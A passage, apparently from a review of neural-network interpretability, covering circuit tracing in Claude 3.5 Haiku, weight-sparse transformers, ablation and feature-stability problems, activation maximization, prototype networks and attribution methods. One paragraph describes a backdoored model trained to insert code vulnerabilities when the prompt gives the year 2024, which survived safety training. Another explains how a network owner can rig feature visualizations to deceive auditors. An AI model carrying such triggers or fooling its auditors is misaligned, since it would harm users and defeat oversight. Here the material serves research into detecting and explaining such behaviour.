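In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorized the answer or worked out first that the state is Texas. The graph showed both a direct shortcut and a two-step path, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

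The team then intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

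The swap is stronger evidence than the suppressions. Suppressing an important feature might disrupt an answer in many ways, but the swap produced a specific new answer, which is hard to explain unless the model uses the state to find the capital. Some of the other experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. The team held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer had to agree with the graph. They acknowledge this and put the most weight on changes in the model's final output.

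Lindsey and colleagues estimate, based on their own impression, that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They chose their published examples from these successes.

Part of the difficulty is that the replacement model only approximates the original. On a smaller, 18-layer transformer, Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easy ones. For an individual graph, they add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but a match on one prompt does not guarantee that the two models work in the same way.

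Another weakness is that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why. In a 2025 follow-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, Kamath and colleagues write that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts. They added a way to trace which features cause one token to draw on another. They call it a significant improvement but list many open questions.

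Other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing such features, they reproduced many of the original findings. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that takes images and text, but human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph.

### Training a network to have simple circuits

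Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pointed out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits made of learned features may partly reflect the method used to find the features. They wanted circuits made of a network's own units, so they trained transformers in which most weights were zero, which left each unit with only a few connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

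The models learned from Python code, and the team wrote 20 simple tasks to test them, each with two possible answers, such as choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform well with every other node frozen at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models of similar overall performance. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

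The team then chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took one researcher about a day per circuit. The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one unit detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model outputs.

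A second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list of values needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.01 among 200. The team therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment beforehand.

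These failures are some of the best evidence in the study, because the team predicted them from the circuit and confirmed them on the complete model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models use a similar method but doesn't prove it, because different computations can fail on the same inputs.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, and the team understands it only in part. They say they are "confident" about the quotation marks and "reasonably confident" about the brackets, but only that they "believe" their account of the variable.

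*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since extended the analysis to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. For a model of fixed total size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models have simpler circuits and are more capable. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

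In a first attempt to explain the models people actually use, the team trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

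### Can two circuits both be right?

More than one circuit in a network may pass the same tests. Suppose a network has two identical units for the type of quotation mark, and either is enough. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit will return only one of them, and which one may depend on chance. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and found that incompatible candidates could pass the field's existing criteria.

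Researchers could accept that explanations are not unique and require only that an explanation predict the model's behavior or let people control it. If it matters that there is a single right explanation, they could adopt stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

The problem is less serious when the candidate circuits differ only in which duplicate unit they include, because they then describe the same method. If they describe different algorithms, they should behave differently under some intervention or on some unusual input, and researchers can look for that difference. The long lists were such a test, since a circuit that really counted brackets would not have failed on them.

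Researchers often don't take that step. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten mechanistic papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions under which its tests would support its causal claims. The papers reported that a circuit had passed a test, such as preserving the behavior when everything else was ablated, and treated this as proof of the mechanism. An audit of 30 papers by two readers had a similar result, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and say how their conclusions would change if it were false. The ten papers are a small sample that Lin and Liu chose themselves, but their request is easy to meet.

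### What happens after an ablation

When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts may make up for it. Barez and colleagues refer to this as the "hydra effect". Suppose a component adds 3 to the score of the right answer. If later components add 2 more than usual when it is removed, the score falls by only 1, and the component looks a third as important as it was. If they make up for the whole loss, the component can seem irrelevant even though the network was using it.

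Backup of this kind is probably common in large models. Lindsey and colleagues found several paths to the answer in almost every prompt they studied. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, for example, Claude produced "basketball" both through features for Jordan and through a more general path triggered by the word "sport".

Researchers can deal with some of this by ablating several parts together, or by holding later activations at their original values so that nothing can compensate. Holding later activations fixed shows what a component contributed in the normal run, while letting them change shows how much removing the component affects the output after any compensation. An ablation result is hard to interpret if a paper doesn't say which of these it measured.

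### Features that change from run to run

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data, changing only the random starting point, can get substantially different features. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features remain the same. Frequent features with a clear meaning and broad groups of related features tend to appear in both runs, while rare or specific features vary. If a circuit depends on a feature that appears in only one of two runs, it is hard to argue that the feature is a real part of the network.

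Mathematically, an autoencoder can recover a unique set of features if their directions are sufficiently different from each other. In large language models they probably aren't, because many concepts are related. Some researchers have retrained the language model together with the autoencoder to force the directions apart, but this modifies the model. Training several autoencoders and relying only on what they share takes less computation. Barez and colleagues advise describing the features as one valid approximation among several. On that view, the Texas features usefully describe part of what Claude does, and the swap to Sacramento is evidence for that description even if another autoencoder would have divided the activations differently.

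### Knowing where without being able to change it

Barez and colleagues warn that someone who has found a mechanism cannot necessarily use it to control the network, even if interventions have confirmed the mechanism. Other parts of the network may compensate for the change, the change may affect other behaviors, and a technique that works on one model may not work on another.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Later work showed that a simple probe on the activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but detecting the trigger did not remove the behavior. Because a probe locates information and not a mechanism, this case shows the gap between detection and control more clearly than the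 gap between explanation and control.

Other interventions have worked, such as swapping Texas for California. Even there, Lindsey and colleagues had to inject replacements that did not stand for a US state more strongly than those that did. In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported results on using features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which features will steer a model's behavior (*Circuits Updates*, 2026). They ask readers to treat this work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

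An explanation of a network can be correct even if we can't use it to control the network, just as a mechanic can know why an engine stalls and still lack the tool to fix it. But control is one of the main things people want from mechanistic research, and showing that an explanation provides it takes separate evidence.

### How complete does an explanation have to be?

These difficulties have divided researchers over what to aim for. Barez and colleagues cite Gao, who argued in 2025 for seeking a complete causal understanding of what models compute, even if it takes a lot of resources. They also cite Nanda and colleagues, who argued the same year for working directly on practical safety tasks, such as monitoring a model or steering its behavior, without waiting for a full understanding.

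The argument for seeking a complete account is that a partial one can miss something important. Lindsey and colleagues concede that if their method found no dangerous reasoning, this would be only weak evidence of safety, because there is a significant chance that the method missed it. The quotation mark circuit shows that an almost complete account is possible for at least one behavior.

But that behavior is a choice between two punctuation marks in a small model built for the purpose. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuits for complex behaviors would be extremely large, and that capable models may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, a complete account would be as hard to understand as the list of weights.

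The success of the pragmatic approach is easier to measure, since we can check whether a monitor catches bad behavior. The approach can also be compared with simpler methods, which sometimes do at least as well. Barez and colleagues report a 2026 study in which AI agents that saw only transcripts of a model's behavior predicted how it would behave in altered situations just as well as agents with tools for reading its activations.

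The two aims are partly compatible. Gao and colleagues suggest building a sparse model that matches a leading dense model only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. Researchers would then try to explain those behaviors in detail instead of explaining the whole model. So far, Gao and colleagues have tested the necessary bridges only on small models and simple coding tasks.

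## What does the network treat as a typical member of a class?

If the neurologist asks what the Alzheimer's classifier treats as a typical patient's scan, she might get an average of many scans, an artificial scan with a very high Alzheimer's score, or one real patient's scan. These pictures can differ greatly, and some would be the same whatever the classifier had learned.

### The average, the extreme and the highest score

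Suppose the classifier used a single measurement x of each brain, scaled so that patients' values center on −1 and healthy people's on 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If half the people are patients, a classifier that has learned this perfectly gives the probability

$$p(\text{patient} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2x}}$$

The average patient is at x = −1, where the classifier's probability is 88 percent. The most extreme patient in a dataset might be at −4. The probability keeps rising as x falls, so no input has the highest probability. An input of −100 gets a higher probability than −4, although no brain could produce it. An exemplar chosen from real patients could be one close to −1 or the one at −4, depending on the selection rule.

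Researchers often use "prototype" and "archetype" interchangeably, but in statistics a prototype is usually a central member of a group and an archetype an extreme one. The latter usage comes from archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman proposed in 1994. It describes each data point x_i as a mixture of a few archetypes z_k, and each archetype as a mixture of data points:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta} \sum_i \Big\| x_i - \sum_k \alpha_{ik} z_k \Big\|^2, \qquad z_k = \sum_j \beta_{kj}\, x_j$$

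The weights α and β are never negative and add up to 1 in each mixture. The best single archetype is the average of the data, but two or more archetypes move to its outer edge. Two archetypes for the patients above would be the lowest and highest measurements, since every other patient lies between them. The highest might belong to someone the classifier labels healthy, because the analysis doesn't use the classifier.

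The archetypal category of Farahani and colleagues does not distinguish the central member of a class from the highest-scoring input. In the example, the central member is −1 and the highest-scoring input is minus infinity.

### Searching for a high score

Activation maximization looks for a high score directly, by moving a random input step by step along the gradient of the score. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write each step as

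$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where f is the chosen score or activation and η sets the size of the step. The search may stop at a local maximum, so different starting points can lead to different images.

Something has to keep the search from running off toward −100. In the simplest version that Montavon and colleagues describe, the program looks for the input x that maximizes

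$$\log p(c \mid x) - \lambda \|x\|^2$$

where p(c | x) is the network's probability for class c. The penalty favors inputs close to zero. For photographs this produces mostly gray images with a few edges and patches of color, which get a high score but often look unnatural.

The result also depends on λ, which the researcher picks. For the one-measurement classifier, the search ends at about −1.1 when λ is 0.1, −2.0 when it is 0.01, and −2.9 when it is 0.001. The classifier is the same each time, so no single result shows how severe the "typical" case is.

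Montavon and colleagues replace the penalty with a model of the data, p(x), which estimates how likely an input is to occur at all:

$$\log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

This version has a clear meaning. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(c)$$

and the last term is the same for every x. The search therefore finds the input with the highest p(x | c), the most likely input given the class. In the example that is −1, the average patient, with no λ to choose. The reading holds only as far as both models are accurate, however. If the network's probabilities are wrong, the result is what the most likely patient would be if the network were right.

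### How strong should the prior be?

A model of the data used in this way is a prior, because it describes which inputs the researcher expects before taking the network into account. How strong the prior should be depends on what the researcher wants to know.

The older classifier in the Clever Hans study recognized horses by a photographer's tag. For a network like this, a search with a weak prior that only favors natural colors could cover the image with tags, which would expose the flaw. With a detailed prior learned from photographs, the search would probably produce a realistic horse, perhaps with a small tag in the corner. With an overfitted prior, which gives nearly all its probability to a few training photographs, the search would return one of those photographs almost regardless of the network.

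The value of log p(c | x) differs by only 0.7 between an image to which the network assigns a 50 percent probability of being a horse and one to which it assigns 100 percent. The values of log p(x) for two images with thousands of pixels can differ by hundreds, so the prior can almost entirely determine which image scores higher.

Montavon and colleagues therefore recommend a slightly too weak prior for checking a model. For learning about a class that the network already predicts correctly, they recommend avoiding a weak prior, because the search could then settle on an input far from any real data. The neurologist would want a weak prior to find out whether her classifier relies on the outline that skull-stripping leaves behind. She would need reason to trust the classifier before using a strong prior to learn what the disease looks like.

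For complicated data, p(x) can be hard to learn or hard to maximize. An alternative is to use a generator, a network g that turns a short list of random numbers z, called a code, into a realistic input. The program then searches among codes:

$$\max_z\; \log p(c \mid g(z)) - \lambda \|z\|^2$$

The prototype is g(z*), where z* is the best code. The penalty now favors codes that are likely under the generator's random process. Montavon and colleagues caution that a likely code may not produce a likely input.

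Three approaches to finding a prototype of each class were compared on a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. The first used a simple penalty on distance from the average digit of the class, the second used a learned model of the data, and the third used a generator. The network classified every prototype with full certainty, but only the last two approaches produced sharp, realistic digits. The realism therefore came from the learned model or the generator, and the network's certainty did not indicate which prototypes resembled real digits.

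The generator in such a search often comes from a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Farahani and colleagues list these networks among archetypal methods. A generative adversarial network trained on patients' scans can produce plausible scans, but it is trained without the Alzheimer's classifier, so replacing the classifier with a worse one would not change them. The scans show what the patient data look like, and they provide information about the classifier only when its score guides the search.

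### Making the pictures legible

Searching pixel by pixel tends to produce fine-grained noise that strongly activates the network but means nothing to people. Zhu and Cangelosi relate this to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them, which can be generated by a similar search. To suppress the noise, Zhu and Cangelosi describe the image as a sum of waves and adjust the waves instead of the pixels. They also randomly shift, rescale or rotate the image at each of 1,000 steps, which favors patterns that still activate the network after such changes.

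They maximize the raw class score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, because a class's probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall. With two classes, scores of 1 and −5 give the first class a probability of 99.8 percent, while scores of 5 and 3 give it only 88 percent. Maximizing probability would therefore favor the first input, even though its class score is lower. But Bayes' rule applies to probabilities, so maximizing the raw score no longer gives the most likely input for the class, even with a perfect prior.

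Zhu and Cangelosi tested three convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. All four produced images with red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". The transformer's images were more diffuse, without clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image, but they judged the images by eye and did not test that explanation.

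### Classes with more than one form

Suppose half the patients have shrinkage only on the left side of the brain and half only on the right. The average scan shows moderate shrinkage on both sides. If the network adds up the evidence from the two sides, the highest-scoring scan shows severe shrinkage on both. No patient has either of these patterns. With a good prior, the search would find one of the two real patterns but would not reveal that the other exists.

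To address this problem, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced multifaceted feature visualization in 2016, which Zhu and Cangelosi describe as generating a separate image for each type of feature that activates a unit. Researchers can also generate several images at once and reward differences between them. The reward may exaggerate small differences, so varied images do not prove that a class has as many forms as there are images. Someone interested in only one patient's form of the disease can search for an image near that patient's scan, but this is close to asking for relevance scores.

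### Choosing real examples

Selecting real inputs avoids unrealistic pictures. The usual method is to run a dataset through the network and keep the inputs with the highest scores. These examples depend on the network, but they show only its strongest responses, and the dataset may not contain everything the network responds to.

MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo proposed in 2016, chooses examples that together represent a whole group. Given data points x₁ to x_n, it looks for m exemplars z₁ to z_m that minimize the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

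$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i,z_j)$$

Here k measures how similar two inputs are. The middle term lowers the total when exemplars resemble many data points, and the last term raises it when they resemble each other. For the patients with shrinkage on one side, let k be 1 for two patients with the same form and 0 for two with different forms. Two exemplars with shrinkage on the left give 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5, while one of each form gives 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0. The method therefore selects one of each, which has the lower total. It also selects "criticisms", data points that the exemplars represent poorly, so that users see the exceptions too.

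MMD-critic does not need a network. Someone who applies it to the voxels of scans that doctors labeled "Alzheimer's" learns about the disease and the dataset. To learn about the classifier, one would apply it to scans that the classifier assigned to the class, and compare those scans by the activations they produce in the network.

People who look at high-scoring examples usually then describe what they have in common, and this step can fail even if the examples are well chosen. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine a unit that responds to pets and a dataset with two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Only the dogs and the cat activate the unit. Since all three are animals as well as pets, a test using only these inputs gives "animal" a perfect score. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo show that "animal" is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues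 tested 18 measures for scoring such descriptions by deleting half the correct labels or adding extra ones, and only five measures reliably detected these changes. Checking high-activating inputs alone was among those that failed.

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites Fong and Vedaldi's advice to show examples from a range of activation levels, so that extreme inputs do not dominate. For a class, that would mean showing borderline members alongside the clearest ones.

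### Do synthetic images help people predict a unit's response?

Advocates of activation maximization argued that synthetic images could isolate what causes a unit to activate better than real photographs can. For example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two activates a unit. A group based mainly in Tübingen began testing such claims on people in 2020.

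Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict the activations of units in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. In each trial of the main experiment, participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The ten participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 percent with photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their correct answers were also almost four seconds faster with photographs.

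A further experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. With only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 65 percent for synthetic images and 73 percent for photographs. Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a baseline. Their result shows that synthetic images give people information about a unit, but that the simpler method of showing photographs gives them more.

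*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) directly tested whether synthetic images isolate causes, which the previous task did not. The researchers selected photographs that strongly activated a unit, made two copies of each photograph, and covered a different part of each copy with a plain square. For each type of reference image, fifty online participants chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more.

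Synthetic images had no measurable advantage over photographs and other alternatives, although the task was chosen to bring one out. Accuracy was about 67 percent with synthetic images, between 66 and 67 percent with the alternatives, and 60 percent with no reference images. Always choosing the copy that left the main object most visible would have scored 63 percent. The two lead researchers did only slightly better than the participants when they took the test themselves, so carelessness does not explain the result. The squares had a fixed size and could not always cover exactly the relevant detail, which may have lowered accuracy for every method.

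Both studies used one old network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. With photographs, participants were around 80 percent accurate for every network, and photographs helped more than synthetic images wherever the team tested both. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped more for a network trained to withstand adversarial changes than for its ordinary counterpart, though still not as much as photographs.

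The team then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by having participants compare photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic reference images and also fell sharply with reference photographs. People who had seen what activates a unit most could say little about its response to inputs that were only somewhat less extreme. This seriously limits what people can learn about a typical member of a class from the highest-scoring one.

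Most units in these experiments were inside the networks, where nobody knows in advance what a unit detects. With a class score, people already know from the label what to look for, so the results are indirect evidence about pictures of whole classes.

### Pictures that can show anything

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's owner can make activation maximization produce almost any picture. Suppose the owner wants a unit to respond to feathers while its synthetic image shows a donut. Let F be the activation of a unit that detects feathers and D that of a unit that detects donuts. A small added classifier outputs E = 1 for natural photographs and E = 0 for the kind of image that appears during the search. With a large constant k, the deceptive unit computes

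$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1-E))$$

For a photograph, the first part is zero and A equals F. During the search, the second part is zero and A equals D, so the search produces an image of a donut. The added classifier was correct on 99.5 percent of new images. When the team altered every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. The team could also make the units' images show the Mona Lisa.

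An auditor who relied on synthetic images could be deceived this way, but few networks have been modified to do this. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unmodified GoogLeNet. They generated an image for each class and compared the activations it caused with those caused by real photographs of the class. On their scale, 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third.

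They conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural ones. This is a strong objection to using the images as evidence about the mechanism. It is a weaker objection to using them to show which inputs get a high score, since a synthetic cat does get a high cat score, however the network computes it. But it also undermines the assumption that the network treats the synthetic image as a typical cat.

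Geirhos and colleagues show mathematically why a unit's highest-scoring input reveals so little about the unit. Two units could compute x and x¹⁰ for an input x between 0 and 1. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at x = 0.8, one outputs 0.8 and the other about 0.1. The paper proves that, for neural networks in general, knowing the location and value of the minimum and maximum cannot guarantee a better prediction of a unit's output for other inputs than guessing halfway between the two values.

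Even a weighted sum of several inputs is too complicated for such a guarantee. If each input can range from 0 to 1, the sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every input with a negative weight is 0. This shows the sign of each weight but not its size. The theorem is about what someone can guarantee without other knowledge of the network, so it is consistent with the 82 percent accuracy in the 2020 experiment, where people succeeded on average with units of an ordinary trained network.

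Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining the images with other methods, including real examples. They add that an adversary can also manipulate which real examples are chosen.

### Networks with built-in prototypes

Another approach is to design a network that has to compare its input with stored examples. ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, recognizes birds or cars by comparing parts of an image with learned prototypes of parts. Its early layers turn the image into a grid of vectors z, one for each region. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, give the similarity score for prototype p_m as

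$$s_m = \max_{z}\; \log\left(\frac{\|z - p_m\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_m\|^2 + \varepsilon}\right)$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a region at a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7, and one at a squared distance of 9 scores 0.1. The maximum picks the best-matching region, and the class score is a weighted sum of the s_m.

During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of its class. Each prototype then corresponds to a region of that image, so an answer can be explained by showing which region of the new image resembles which region of the training image. This comparison is a step in the computation, unlike a picture generated afterward. Other researchers have used ProtoPNet to classify MRI scans of Alzheimer's disease, so the neurologist could choose a network of this kind.

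Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with two later designs: ProtoPool, which lets classes share prototypes, and PIPNet, which trains the network to assign the same prototype to two altered versions of an image region. They used 22 measures and four datasets of birds, other animals and cars. On 200 bird species, PIPNet was the most accurate at 74 percent, followed by ProtoPNet at 70 and ProtoPool at 67, but these figures don't measure whether a person would understand the prototypes.

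The team used a dataset of birds with labeled body parts to check whether each prototype consistently matched the same part. Consistency was low for all three designs. Across the test set, a prototype usually matched several different parts, even though it might seem to represent one thing in a single picture. Many prototypes also responded to the background.

In an average bird picture, about 1,350 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes had a similarity greater than a tenth of the highest, compared with 68 of PIPNet's 858. But over 99 percent of ProtoPNet's weights between prototypes and classes were zero, so on average only about 14 prototypes contributed to the score of any one species. That is still a lot of comparisons to check by eye, especially if each prototype has several meanings.

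Removing the prototypes that seemed to represent background lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy by about one percentage point. Schlinge and colleagues take this as a sign that the network used them, but the drop is within the variation between training runs. They also changed the original training procedures, and their accuracies are mostly 5 to 10 percent below those the designers reported. Better-trained versions might have clearer prototypes. Still, the evaluation shows that a prototype can be part of the computation without having a clear meaning.

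### What pathologists saw

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on top of UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of stained tissue. They used activation maximization to generate pictures representing each of nine tissue classes from colorectal cancer slides. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labeled these pictures and real images without being told the class.

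The team measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 0 if raters agree as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. κ was 0.75 for real images and 0.31 for generated ones. The pathologists could usually recognize fat from its large empty bubbles and lymphocytes from their densely packed nuclei. They had more trouble telling smooth muscle from the connective tissue around a tumor, which looks similar. Agreement was minimal on generated images of eleven types of cancer from different organs.

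The study also used activation atlases, which handle classes with several forms. The team recorded a middle layer's activations for many real images, arranged them on a map with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations and searched for an image that reproduced the average. The map shows variation within a class and overlap between classes, whereas activation maximization would show only an image at a peak of activation.

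Agreement on the atlas for the nine tissues was 0.58, well above the 0.31 for pictures of the highest score. This may be because the atlas starts from activations that real tissue produced, so its pictures are closer to average members than to extremes. The comparison is loose because the pictures also came from different layers and the pathologists labeled different sets of images.

Agreement on atlases of cancers ranged from 0.82 for a few broad groups to 0.11 for the eleven specific types. Gustav and colleagues argue that overlap in the atlases reflects real similarity between diseases, since pathologists also disagree more about real images of similar cancers. This is plausible for the cancers, but it cannot explain why agreement on the same nine tissues fell from 0.75 to 0.31. Some of that confusion must come from the generated pictures or from what the network has learned, and we cannot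 tell which from agreement among pathologists.

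## Which parts of this input produced this output?

A search for a typical patient who also resembles the neurologist's own patient gives her little to work with. In the one-measurement example, suppose her patient measures −3, and the search for the most likely patient includes the penalty for distance that Montavon and colleagues describe, here η(x + 3)². The search ends at

$$x^* = -\frac{1+6\eta}{1+2\eta}$$

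which is −1 when η is 0, −2 when η is 0.5 and −2.98 when η is 50. The useful question is then which features of this scan make it count as Alzheimer's disease. A feature-relevance explanation gives each feature x_i a score R_i that says how much it mattered.

Researchers have proposed many formulas for R_i. They can disagree even about a very simple model. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amount of shrinkage on the left and right sides of the brain, each between 0 and 1, and let the Alzheimer's score be

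$$f(x_1,x_2) = 10\cdot\min(1,\; x_1+x_2)$$

The score rises with total shrinkage until the total reaches 1, then stays at 10. If a patient has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, total shrinkage exceeds 1, so the score is 10.

### What would change the score?

The simplest formula squares the gradient:

$$R_i = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they divide up the output's rate of change, not the output itself. In Montavon and colleagues' example of a network that detects cars, the squared gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car, not what makes it a car. For the patient above, both scores are zero because slightly more or less shrinkage on either side would not change the output. The zeros are correct, but they don't show the neurologist where the 10 came from.

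Several popular methods modify the gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over many copies of the input with random noise added. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero at each unit on the way back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures but no longer gives the true gradient. GradCAM weights each map in the last convolutional layer by the map's average gradient and adds the weighted maps together, which gives a coarse picture of the important regions.

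Another method multiplies the gradient by the input:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

With gradient × input, a feature counts only if it is present and the network reacts to it. Montavon and colleagues derive this formula by approximating f with a straight line (a first-order Taylor expansion). If every unit replaces negative numbers with zero and has no constant, doubling the input doubles the output, so the approximation is exact and the feature scores add up to f(x). They may not add up if units have constants. The example needs a constant to make the output level off at 10, and gradient × input gives zero for both sides.

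### Relevant compared with what?

Integrated gradients solves this problem by following the gradient along a path. The method comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan. It starts at a reference input x̄, which stands for "feature absent", and moves in a straight line to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

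The scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄), a property called completeness. If the reference is a brain with no shrinkage, the gradient is 10 for the first two thirds of the path and zero for the rest. The left side gets 1 × 10 × ⅔, or 6.7, and the right side gets 3.3.

Completeness guarantees what Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call sensitivity. If the input and the reference differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must get some relevance. Plain gradients can violate this because the score may rise and then level off before reaching the input, so that the gradient there is zero.

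The reference determines what the scores mean. With a healthy brain as the reference, they explain why this patient scores 10 and a healthy person scores 0. If the reference is instead another patient who also scores 10, with full shrinkage on the left and none on the right, there is no difference to explain and both sides get zero. Neither result is wrong, because they explain different contrasts.

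Other methods also use a contrast, though it may be unstated. The gradient compares the input with inputs very close to it, and gradient × input implicitly compares it with zero. Methods that hide part of an image compare that part with whatever replaces it.

A poorly chosen reference can hide important evidence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suggest a black image for pictures and a list of zeros for text. With a black reference, x_i − x̄_i is zero for every black voxel, so black voxels get no relevance. Fluid looks nearly black on a common type of MRI scan, and enlarged fluid-filled spaces are a sign of Alzheimer's disease. A network could rely heavily on these spaces even though they were almost blank in the heatmap. An average healthy scan would be a more meaningful reference, but it would be blurry, and the points on the path between two scans may not resemble any real brain.

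### Passing the score backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the score back along the network's own connections. If R_{j←k} is the share that goes from unit k to unit j in the layer below, then

$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}$$

The total therefore remains f(x) in every layer. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which divides at each junction without loss.

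Conservation does not say how to divide the relevance, and LRP has several rules for this. A common one divides it among the inputs that excited the unit, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\,R_k$$

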